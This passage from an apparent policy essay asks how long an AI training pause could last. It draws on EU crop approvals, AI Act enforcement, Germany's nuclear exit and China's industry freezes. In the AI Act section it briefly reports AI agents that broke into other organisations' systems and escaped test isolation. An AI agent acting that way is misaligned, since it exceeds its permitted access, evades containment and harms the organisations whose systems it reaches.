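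The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. Ministers voted that month on a modified sweetcorn, and four of the five states still voted against it, although they now had the rules they had asked for. The Council was deadlocked again, but this time the Commission used its power and approved the sweetcorn in May. Anyone designing an AI pause to last until safety rules are ready should expect some governments to raise a new objection once those rules are in place.

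The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU's lawyers answered that no moratorium existed, because no law or decision had created one. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that a moratorium had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003 and had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay". The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe. The complaint may have hurried the Commission, but the ruling came more than two years after the halt had ended.

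Imports then resumed, one Commission decision at a time, but the EU has approved only one new crop for planting since 1998. That crop was a starch potato, approved in 2010, and a court annulled the approval three years later. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed a new maize, short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. The law then required the Commission to approve the maize, but it never did. Farmers in the EU still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain.

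The EU tried to break the deadlock in March 2015 by letting each state ban the planting of approved crops on its own territory, for reasons such as land use or farm policy. The Commission hoped that governments that could opt out would stop blocking crops for everyone else. Seventeen states and four regions soon opted out, but the Commission has approved no new crop for planting since.

Gene editing shows how hard it was to loosen the restriction on purpose. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old rules also cover gene-edited plants. The Commission proposed an exemption in July 2023. Governments disagreed, partly about patents, and held it up in the Council until March 2025. Negotiators reached a deal that December. The deal exempts plants from most of the rules if they have a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced, and states cannot ban planting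 them. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers do not qualify.

Legislators needed more than seven years to agree on narrowing the restriction that one judgment had extended in a day. Tsebelis expects this pattern wherever the Council finds it hard to overrule judges and officials.

The five states of 1999 have about 32% of the EU's population, so they would now need at least one more state, such as the Netherlands, to pass 35%.

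### What the Commission can do to a model

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and can adjust the threshold.

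The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows its evaluators the same access as a company's own employees, including to the model's weights, and lets them have the company's logging switched off while they work. If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are requests under the Act, but a developer who ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the fines and the other powers.

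These steps take time, so the July regulation adds an urgent route. If there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a first impression that the developer has broken the Act, but it could not use this route against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. The urgent route is also missing from the list of measures in Article 93, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power legislators never granted.

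The Commission has begun with its milder powers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems.

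The Commission has limited resources for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission had also waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it faces American tariff threats. An American president who wants his country's companies back on the European market can change the positions of the governments that vote in the Council.

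### Why this does not reach training abroad

The Act applies to developers who put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It does not apply to research, testing or development before that point, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model in the United States and uses it only to build its next model, the Commission has no sale to restrict.

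The Commission reads its powers somewhat more broadly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Developers should estimate the size of a run before they start it and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. The Commission might therefore learn of a large American training run near its beginning. It could ask questions and warn that the finished model would not be welcome in Europe, but it could not order anyone to stop the run.

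The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may show how broadly the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exclusion for testing does not apply to tests "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real computers. Still, legislators probably had planned trials in mind when they wrote that phrase, and the companies had intended to keep these tests isolated. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the Court sided with the Commission, national governments would have trouble reversing the result, because they would need the Commission to propose the change.

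For now, the EU learns of such events largely from the companies. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Losing European customers would cost a developer revenue, and the threat of that might make it more careful. It is less likely to make a developer stop training. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks under privacy law. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check to get back in, and carried on developing models meanwhile. In 2024 Meta decided to keep some of its new models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere. (Europe does have one hold over training abroad, the Dutch machines that chip makers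 need, but the Dutch government licenses their export.)

The Commission can impose a restriction under Article 93 without the consent of any government or member of the Parliament, so it can lift one just as easily. A new Commission is due in late 2029 and could reverse its predecessor's decisions, much as a new American president can. Developers can also ask the EU's courts to suspend a restriction while they challenge it.

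The halt on modified crops lasted because each crop needed approval before it could be sold, so the Commission's hesitation kept crops off the market. Hesitation has the opposite effect on AI models, which may go on sale unless the Commission intervenes. Legislators could copy the crop rules by requiring a qualified majority of states to approve each frontier model before it enters the EU, with no power for the Commission to decide alone after a deadlock. Four states with 35% of the population could then keep a model out for years. But 15 states, the Parliament and the Commission would first have to agree to these rules, and governments that expect to want the models would have strong reason to refuse.

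## Germany: restrictions that outlast governments

EU member states help make European law but also keep powers of their own. Germany has used those powers to close its nuclear industry, ban research on human embryos and prohibit most fracking for gas. These restrictions have outlasted the governments that adopted them, although parliament largely reversed the nuclear exit in 2010 before restoring it the next year.

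### Who can block a German law

German voters almost never give one party a majority, so a law usually needs the consent of two or three parties. Since May 2025 these have been the conservative CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the centre-left SPD. Together they won 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the elected chamber. That is only 12 more than a majority requires, so the coalition would lose its majority if any of the three left. A party's threat to leave is credible, since the previous coalition broke up over the budget in November 2024.

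Every change of government in Germany since 1949, except the one in 1998, has also left at least one governing party in office. A party that supported a restriction and stays in office can veto its repeal.

The second chamber, the Bundesrat, represents the governments of the 16 states. It is a full veto player only for laws that need its consent, such as constitutional amendments and many laws that affect the states' finances or set procedures for their officials. Consent takes 35 of the 69 votes, so an abstention has the effect of a no vote, and state coalitions usually abstain when their parties disagree. The Bundesrat can only object to other laws, and a majority of all Bundestag members can normally override the objection. Governments therefore prefer to draft bills that do not need its consent.

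The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a law or require the state to compensate people the law harms. EU law also limits what the Bundestag can do, but the limits vary by subject. The EU treaties let each country choose its energy sources, as the Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) notes, so Germany could leave nuclear power without EU approval.

### Out, back in and out again

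The SPD and the Greens took office in October 1998 having promised to end nuclear power. They negotiated with the power companies for more than a year and a half, and their law took effect in April 2002. It banned new plants and allotted each existing reactor an amount of electricity it could generate before it had to close. The law set no closing dates, and companies could transfer allotments from older reactors to newer ones.

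The CDU and CSU disliked the law, but from 2005 they governed with the SPD, whose veto protected it for four years. Their coalition agreement recorded that the partners disagreed about nuclear power and would therefore leave the phase-out unchanged.

In 2009 the CDU and CSU formed a new coalition with the liberal FDP, so neither of the parties that had passed the nuclear exit was still in office. On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag voted by 308 to 289 to let the reactors run for an average of 12 more years. One opponent said during the debate that they had dressed for a day of mourning (Bundestag 2010).

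The Bundesrat might have stopped the extension, because the government had lost its majority there that May after a state election. State officials supervise nuclear plants on behalf of the federal government, so the opposition argued that 12 more years of supervision required the states' consent. The government replied that the officials would only be doing the same work for longer, and did not seek consent. Opponents went to the Constitutional Court, but the case became moot before the judges ruled.

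On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already offline and stayed off. The German states issued the orders under a clause that lets regulators temporarily stop a dangerous reactor. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) criticizes them for acting without independent advice on whether the plants were safe. World Nuclear News is the nuclear industry's news service, but judges later raised similar objections.

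By the time the three months ran out in mid-June, the government had proposed a permanent exit, and the reactors stayed off. On 30 June the Bundestag fixed a closing date for every reactor, with the last to shut by the end of 2022. The official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), records 513 votes for the law, 79 against and 8 abstentions. *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, an entry in the chronicle of the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, reports that the CDU, CSU, FDP, SPD and Greens supported the law and that most of the votes against came from the Left. The Left also opposed nuclear power. A Bundestag committee report shows that it wanted the seven oldest plants closed at once without compensation, while the Greens had proposed 2017 as the final year. The law took effect in August, less than five months after the tsunami.

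| Date | Governing parties | Decision | Bundestag vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | SPD, Greens | Reactors close after producing a fixed amount of electricity | Passed by the governing parties |
| October 2010 | CDU, CSU, FDP | Reactors run 12 years longer on average | 308 to 289 |
| March 2011 | CDU, CSU, FDP | Eight reactors stay off for three months | None |
| June 2011 | CDU, CSU, FDP | Every reactor gets a closing date, the last in 2022 | 513 to 79 |
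| November 2022 | SPD, Greens, FDP | The last three reactors run until 15 April 2023 | 375 to 216 |

The same Bundestag passed the extension and abolished it eight months later. No veto player had lost office, so the governing parties must have changed their positions. Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk. Her critics attributed the change to the 27 March election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party lost to the Greens anyway. Either explanation fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of sudden change better than Tsebelis's model. Germany's decades-old anti-nuclear movement also mattered, as did the exit plan that parliament had already passed once.

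The 2011 law was an ordinary statute. Opposition members wanted to write the nuclear exit into the constitution, where only two-thirds of both chambers could have removed it. One such bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines … Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* (2011), argues that this would also give businesses certainty. The vote of 30 June was well above two-thirds, but the governing parties did not take up the idea, so a simple majority could still change the dates.

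After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, Germany's governing coalition reconsidered its plan to close the last three reactors at the end of the year. The FDP wanted to keep all three running until 2024, while the Greens at first wanted only to hold two in reserve until April 2023. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD used his power to set the government's policy and ordered that all three run until 15 April. The Bundestag agreed in November and allowed the operators to use only fuel already in the plants. The reactors closed on the date Scholz had set, so the worst energy crisis in decades extended their operation by three and a half months. The Greens, the most reluctant of the three parties, had come close to deciding the length of the extension, as the Growth party decided the strictness of the cap in the imaginary coalition.

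### What the courts made of it

The power company RWE challenged the shutdown of its two reactors at Biblis. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the shutdown orders unlawful, because the state had not given RWE a hearing and had not shown that the legal conditions for a shutdown existed. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December. By then the reactors had been off for more than two and a half years, and the summer 2011 law had ended their right to operate.

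An unlawful pause can therefore still work if a lawful one replaces it before the judges decide. RWE could at least use the ruling to claim damages, but a court in Hanover rejected a similar claim by E.ON in 2016 because the company had not challenged the orders in 2011. AI developers who complied with an emergency order in Germany without challenging it would also risk losing their claim to damages.

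The companies also challenged the 2011 law itself and lost on most points. The Federal Constitutional Court held in December 2016 that the exit was not an expropriation, since the state had taken nothing for itself or for anyone else. It also held that parliament could react to Fukushima "even without any new findings as to dangers". A German legislature could probably rely on the same reasoning after an AI disaster abroad. But the judges gave parliament unusually wide freedom because nuclear power carries extreme risks and the state had promoted it from the start. They might not extend all of that freedom to AI.

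The judges found two faults in the exit law. Its fixed dates would stop two companies from generating all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them, and some companies had invested during the few months when the extension was law, trusting that it would last. The judges awarded nothing for the extra 12 years as such, which they regarded as a political decision that the companies had done little to earn, but the brief reversal had still made the exit more expensive.

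Parliament had until June 2018 to fix this. It passed an amendment that summer, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the amendment had never entered into force and told parliament to try again (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*). In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.43 billion. The Swedish company Vattenfall's share was €1.425 billion and RWE's was €880 million, with much smaller sums for EnBW and E.ON (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*). In 2016 Clean Energy Wire had cited a newspaper's estimate that the companies wanted about €19 billion, roughly eight times the agreed sum.

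The compensation, which the state could easily afford, also ended litigation by the exit's best-funded opponents. According to the federal government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, the companies agreed to drop every case about the exit and bring no new ones.

### Why the reactors stay closed

Calls to reopen the plants have grown louder since. The far-right AfD proposed a restart in March 2026, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026) by Taiwan's news agency, CNA. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported a further appeal by experts in November. Other countries are also changing course. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*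 (2026) describes Germany as the big open question after conservatives won Spain's election.

Yet no reactor has reopened. The political obstacle is the SPD. The CDU and CSU promised before the 2025 election to examine a restart, but their coalition agreement with the SPD contains no such plan. The CDU, CSU and AfD together won 360 seats, a comfortable majority that might well favour reopening the plants. But the CDU refuses to govern or legislate with the AfD, and the SPD would probably leave the coalition if it did.

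The practical obstacle to a restart is larger. Since 2002 the law has forbidden new licences for commercial reactors, so a restart would require new legislation before any repairs could begin. The owners have been dismantling the plants and show no interest in running them again. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary from June 2026, discusses a study according to which a restart is possible within four years, but objects that a restart would cost more than it was worth. A company would have to spend heavily upfront and then trust that the next coalition would not close the plant a third time.

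This is an extreme form of policy feedback, because the exit dismantled the industry that would have campaigned against it. But that protection came late. In 2010 all 17 reactors still had their licences and staff, and a new coalition extended their operating lives within 13 months of its election. An AI pause would stay that easy to reverse indefinitely, because chips that stopped training one model could serve customers in the meantime and start training the next within days of a repeal. Unless a pause also limited or removed the chips, it would depend on a committed party staying in government, as the exit did between 2005 and 2009.

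### Embryos, stem cells and shale gas

In October 1990 the Bundestag passed the Embryo Protection Act, which made it a crime to create a human embryo for research or to use one for anything that does not help it survive. Cloning a human or altering heritable genes is punishable by up to five years in prison. The legislators chose criminal law partly because the federal parliament had no general power over reproductive medicine at the time. The governing parties and the opposition SPD had proposed rival bills, both of which would have restricted embryo research.

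The act has changed little since. Its best-known relaxation began in court, after a Berlin doctor tested embryos for genetic defects before implanting them and reported himself to prosecutors. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the act did not forbid such tests. This left supporters of a ban needing a majority in parliament, which they failed to win. In July 2011 the Bundestag voted by 326 to 260 to allow the tests under strict conditions.

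Germany's stem cell law came from a gap in the embryo act, which barred German scientists from deriving stem cells from embryos but did not stop them from importing cells derived abroad. In April 2002 the Bundestag voted 360 to 190 to partly close the gap. The law prohibits imports, but a federal agency can license them for important research if the cells existed before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to ensure that nobody destroyed an embryo to supply a German laboratory.

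The older cells deteriorated, and researchers complained that they were falling behind. In April 2008 the Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the cutoff date to 1 May 2007. Many scientists had wanted the cutoff abolished, but the Bundestag kept both a cutoff and the ban.

Party leaders let members vote according to their consciences in both stem cell votes, as they did on embryo testing. In a free vote the coalition parties lose their vetoes, and a bill needs only a majority of individual members. The result tends to be a compromise near the middle of members' views, which a change of government hardly shifts. The cut-off date is such a compromise, and although neither side is content with it, neither can easily find a majority for anything else.

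The CDU, CSU and SPD passed the fracking ban in 2016 by an ordinary coalition vote. It covers shale, clay, marl and coal seams, and took effect in February 2017. The Greens and the Left voted against it because they wanted to forbid the technique everywhere. Companies may still fracture sandstone, which they had done in Germany since the 1960s. The law also allowed up to four scientific test wells if the state concerned agreed, and required the Bundestag to review the ban in 2021.

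A review threatens a ban much less than an expiry date does. No company drilled a test well, so by 2021 there was no new German evidence to review. Parliament left the law unchanged, and the fracking ban continued. When gas ran short the following year, the FDP asked for fracking to begin, but its coalition partners, the SPD and the Greens, refused. Under a sunset clause, the FDP could have ended the ban by withholding its consent to renewal.

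In all three cases, both governing and opposition parties wanted some restriction, even where they disagreed about its details. Each activity is illegal by default, so the restriction needs no renewal, and hardly any German company lost its main business. Nuclear power, the case with a rich domestic industry, is also the one the Bundestag reversed outright. Four cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that Germany keeps a restriction most reliably when it costs German firms little.

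### The coalition wants more AI

Like the embryo and fracking laws, an AI training cap would cost Germany little, because the country has no frontier developer to stop. But such a cap lacks the political support those laws have.

The present coalition has treated European AI rules mainly as a burden to lighten. In November 2025 the German and French governments called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, and the EU later amended the act to allow a longer one. Germany was also slow to implement the act. Each EU country had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, according to a government bill (Bundesrat, 2026). The Bundestag (2026) passed the law naming Germany's on 11 June 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 28 July, almost a year late. An early election in February 2025 accounts for some of the delay.

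The law gives most of the supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telephone and power networks. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the lead committee welcomes the aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. After three years the government must check whether the new authorities have met that aim, and ask companies for their views on the authorities.

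The committee votes show how far AI is from the consensus of 2011. The coalition parties supported the bill, the Greens and the AfD opposed it, and the Left abstained. Although the Greens and the AfD both opposed the bill, the AfD joined the coalition in several committees in rejecting a resolution by the Greens. The AfD does ask about AI risk, and the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025) records its warning to the government that experiments were already revealing fundamental dangers. But the other parties refuse to work with the AfD, which would make it hard to turn any shared worry into law.

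The Bundesrat did not block Germany's law implementing the EU's AI regulation. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to convene the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate, failed. The law also did not need the Bundesrat's consent. Laws that need it mention it in their opening words, but the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) mentions only the Bundestag there. A pause enforced by a federal agency might also avoid the states' veto, and so might its repeal.

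By the autumn of 2026, the UN Secretary-General was asking for "responsible pacing", but dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for a faster pace in the AI race at his digital summit on 2 November. He also spoke of an epochal shift of power that politicians should meet calmly and with their values in mind. Leisegang (2026) complains in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* that the summit then passed over regulation and returned to growth and the use of data.

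The government's plan for 2030 includes more computing power, capable models and wide use of AI (Menzel, *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, 2026). The target year falls a year after the current parliament's term ends (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie*, 2026). The next government will therefore have to deliver what this coalition has promised, but no law requires it to do so. On 1 December the CDU's website still presented AI as a boost to the economy, in the words of the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger (Kerl, *Bundesregierung fördert KI*, 2026).

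Safety is a smaller part of the government's AI policy. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that the government sees a need for more safety research, is building its capacity to evaluate advanced models and supports common standards. Evaluators would be useful if Germany ever wanted to enforce a pause, but none of these measures slows development.

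German industry is pushing in the same direction as the government. A paper by Bitkom (2026), the association of digital companies, on preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, mainly calls for faster construction of AI data centres, more venture capital and easier access to training data. The association fears that Germany and Europe will otherwise become irrelevant. Companies that want to build and use AI far outnumber the few that train large models, and they would fight a limit on release much harder than a cap on training.

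After Fukushima in 2011, a CDU chancellor dropped her nuclear policy within days, so an AI disaster could also change Germany's position on AI. But she could return to an existing, popular plan to exit nuclear power. A German government that wanted to pause AI would first have to write a plan.

### What Germany could do alone

Germany has much less freedom to restrict AI under the AI Act than it has over energy under the EU treaties. One purpose of the act is to stop member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI on their own, except where the act permits it. They may, for example, set stricter limits on facial recognition and give employees better protection, and the act does not cover military uses. The Federal Network Agency can restrict an individual product that proves dangerous, such as hiring software, but the Commission can overrule it if the restriction is disputed.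 The Commission alone supervises the general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

A national training cap is legally uncertain. The German government could argue that the EU AI Act's exclusion of research and development leaves it free to forbid large training runs on German soil. Developers would answer that the act's preamble lists development among the things that member states may not restrict. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide, and in the meantime a company could train its model in France.

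German courts would also review the cap. The constitution protects freedom of research, which parliament can limit only to protect another constitutional value, such as human life. In a 1978 case about an experimental reactor at Kalkar, the Constitutional Court left decisions about uncertain technological risks mainly to elected politicians, which would help the cap's defenders. Compensation might also be cheaper than it was for nuclear power, because a data centre barred from training frontier models can do other work, whereas a reactor barred from producing electricity is nearly worthless. Under the 2016 judgment, a licence is a permission that its holder does not own, though the use of the plant itself is protected.

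Germany has clearer authority over data centres. Planning and energy supply are largely national matters, and a 2023 law already requires large data centres to meet efficiency standards. The Bundestag could freeze new construction, and state and local authorities could refuse individual projects. That would slow the growth of computing power in Germany, which the coalition has promised to speed up.

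Germany's only leverage over frontier AI abroad is its supply of parts for chipmaking machines. The Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, and no other company can currently replace either supplier. If deliveries stopped, the world would in time run short of new chips, which would affect American and Chinese developers more than any German law on training. But the parts go to the Netherlands, and EU law allows one member state to block trade with another only on narrow grounds such as public security. The German government would need the Dutch government to at least tolerate the move, and both would have to withstand the US government's anger.

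## China: fast restrictions under one leadership

China's cabinet, the State Council, stopped approving new nuclear plants on 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami that struck Fukushima. China's parliament did not vote on the freeze, and no power company challenged it in court. Germany took almost five months to turn its own response to Fukushima into law. The Chinese leadership has since halted other industries almost as abruptly, and it has dropped some of its own policies with even less warning. The common conclusion that China could adopt an AI pause faster than any other country is closer to the truth than the conclusion that it could never convince other governments the pause would last.

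### Who can say no

The seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, make China's main decisions. The National People's Congress formally makes the country's laws, but its nearly 3,000 delegates have never voted down a bill at a full session, because the Party controls both who becomes a delegate and what reaches the floor. Tsebelis counts dominant-party systems as having one veto player. China also has one under his absorption rule, since one party controls every body that could object.

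But a party can contain its own veto players. Under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, the Standing Committee had nine members and aimed for consensus, according to the Hoover Institution. Shortly after Hu stepped down, the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* still described a country led by a committee of seven rather than one man. If consensus required every member to agree, China had nine veto players when it froze nuclear approvals. It still acted within five days, presumably because none of them objected.

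Below the top leadership, many more officials can obstruct a policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), which Brødsgaard calls path-breaking, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy projects and described a system known as fragmented authoritarianism. A Chinese ministry has the same rank as a province, so neither can give the other orders. A project that affects several of them needs the agreement of each, or a leader with enough time and authority to overrule them. Officials argued about the Three Gorges Dam for decades, and when the National People's Congress finally approved it in 1992, about a third of the delegates voted against it or abstained.

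These ministries and provinces are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, because the top leaders can overrule them. But they can delay, dilute or quietly ignore an order. The Diplomat (2022) describes the same pattern in how local governments struggled to carry out Beijing's COVID policy.

Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, has gathered much more power in his own hands. In 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. China Leadership Monitor lists norms that used to restrain a leader, such as retirement rules, the beginnings of an orderly succession and a tacit agreement not to pursue the most senior officials for corruption, and finds none of them fully intact. Neither Joseph Fewsmith nor Andrew Nathan doubts that Xi's role is unusually large, but Fewsmith thinks he has pushed institutions aside to centralise power, while Nathan thinks he has followed and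 even strengthened them.

Scholars also disagree about whether fragmentation has ended. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* argues that the model no longer fits foreign policy under Xi. A scholar interviewed in CKGSB's *A political give and take* still sees foreign and security policy as the product of constant bargaining, distortion "and even defiance". Both could be right if Xi decides and others bargain over how to carry out his decision. An AI pause touches national security and relations with the United States, so Xi would almost certainly decide on it himself. Provinces would then have to find and stop the training runs, and some would have reasons to let them continue.

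### Whose support the leadership needs

A ruler whom nobody can veto can still lose power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory around this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

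A simplified version shows why a small coalition tends to be loyal. Let *S* be the size of the selectorate, *W* the size of the winning coalition and *R* the total value of the rewards a leader can hand out. Each member of the coalition receives *R*/*W*. A member who defects to a challenger might not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger picks supporters at random, the defector has a *W*/*S* chance of a place and an expected reward of (*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S*.

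Suppose *R* is 1,000 and *S* is 10,000. With a coalition of 200, a loyal member gets 5 and a defector can expect 0.1. With a coalition of 5,000, the figures are 0.2 and 0.1, so a defector risks losing much less. Leaders with small coalitions can therefore pursue policies that most people dislike, as long as they keep a few supporters happy.

China's Central Committee has about 200 full members, who formally elect the Politburo. Susan Shirk, who studied the economic reforms of the 1980s, pointed out that the top leaders also appoint the officials who sit on the committee, so influence runs both ways. Even Deng Xiaoping could not simply order the reforms. As The Diplomat (2023) summarises Shirk's account, he built a coalition of provincial governors and managers of light industry against heavy industry and the military-industrial complex. He then widened the coalition by letting the losing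 side share in the growth.

China's winning coalition includes provincial leaders, generals and the heads of ministries and security services, but not the founders of AI companies. Some of its members have a stake in AI. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheap rent. Xi could compensate a province for lost investment fairly cheaply, but compensating the army for falling behind its American counterpart would be harder.

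The theory also predicts that leaders with small coalitions will neglect public goods, and protection from dangerous AI is a public good. But AI that escapes control could threaten the Party's rule. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI, including a risk to the security of the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). That gives the leadership a selfish reason for caution, though censorship might address much of that concern.

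This analysis is only a rough guide, because nobody outside the Party can count its winning coalition. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone also re-examined the theory's statistical evidence in 2008 and found that the main results weakened once they controlled properly for democracy.

### Reactors, games, mines and embryos

The 2011 nuclear freeze stopped new approvals, but builders carried on with more than two dozen reactors already under construction, subject to safety checks. On 24 October 2012 the State Council resumed approvals for a few coastal sites and ruled out inland plants until at least 2015. Companies had already prepared inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, where critics worried about the water supply and contamination of the Yangtze. More than fifteen years after Fukushima, none of those plants has been approved.

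The longest-lasting part of the freeze, the halt on inland plants, never needed a law. A nuclear plant is illegal until the State Council approves it, and the State Council has not approved the inland ones. The restriction has also been easy for nuclear companies to accept, because the government approved ten or eleven coastal reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, which gave them plenty of work.

Video game publishers similarly need a licence number before they can charge players. New licences stopped in March 2018, when the Party's propaganda department took over licensing from a state regulator, and resumed that December. They stopped again from July 2021 until April 2022. During the second freeze, the government limited children to about three hours of online play a week. Regulators announced neither freeze, so companies found out when the expected lists of new licences did not appear. Large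 publishers relied on income from their existing games, while thousands of small firms closed.

Investors in China's video game industry have no veto over regulation, but they have some influence because the leadership dislikes stock market crashes. In December 2023 regulators proposed limits on how much players could spend, and the two largest publishers, Tencent and NetEase, lost nearly $80 billion in market value. Within weeks the official in charge of licensing had lost his post and the draft rules were no longer on the regulator's website.

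In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Sichuan ordered mines to close within about a month, and in September national ministries banned new mines and began phasing out the rest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of worldwide mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then rose to 22% by September. The Centre located miners by their internet addresses, so some had probably hidden their location for a while. Industry estimates still put China's share at around 14% in late 2025.

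Local officials were part of the problem. Some had courted cryptocurrency mines, which bought surplus electricity and brought in money. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company. The severe sentence suggests that Beijing takes defiance seriously, but also that provinces do not always obey.

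The ban on gene-edited babies took longer. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence and jailed him for three years. In December 2020 the legislature passed a law, effective March 2021, that made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Laboratories may still edit embryos for research if they don't implant them.

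| Restriction | Time to adopt | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants, 2011 | 5 days after the tsunami | 19 months on the coast, over 15 years inland | Steady approvals on the coast, none inland |
| Game licences, 2018 | No announcement | 9 months | Licensing resumed |
| Game licences, 2021 | No announcement | Almost 9 months | Licensing resumed with limits on children's play |
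| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | 4 months from first warning to national ban | Still in force | Covert mining returned |
| Implanting edited embryos | 25 months after He's announcement | Still in force | Embryo research continues |

China acts fastest when officials can withhold a permission that an industry already needs. When it writes a criminal law, it can take longer than the US Congress took to act on TikTok. Of the quick freezes, only the mining ban substantially restricted existing business, and it had the worst evasion. A cap on AI training would resemble the mining ban more than the others, because Chinese developers would have to stop something they now do without needing permission.

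### Thirty-five years, and a few weeks

In September 1980 the Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. The policy lasted until the end of 2015, with exceptions, especially for rural couples whose first child was a girl. Every leader from Deng to Xi could have ended it. In the early 1990s births fell below the level that keeps a population stable, and from 2004 a group of prominent demographers urged the leadership to relax the rules.

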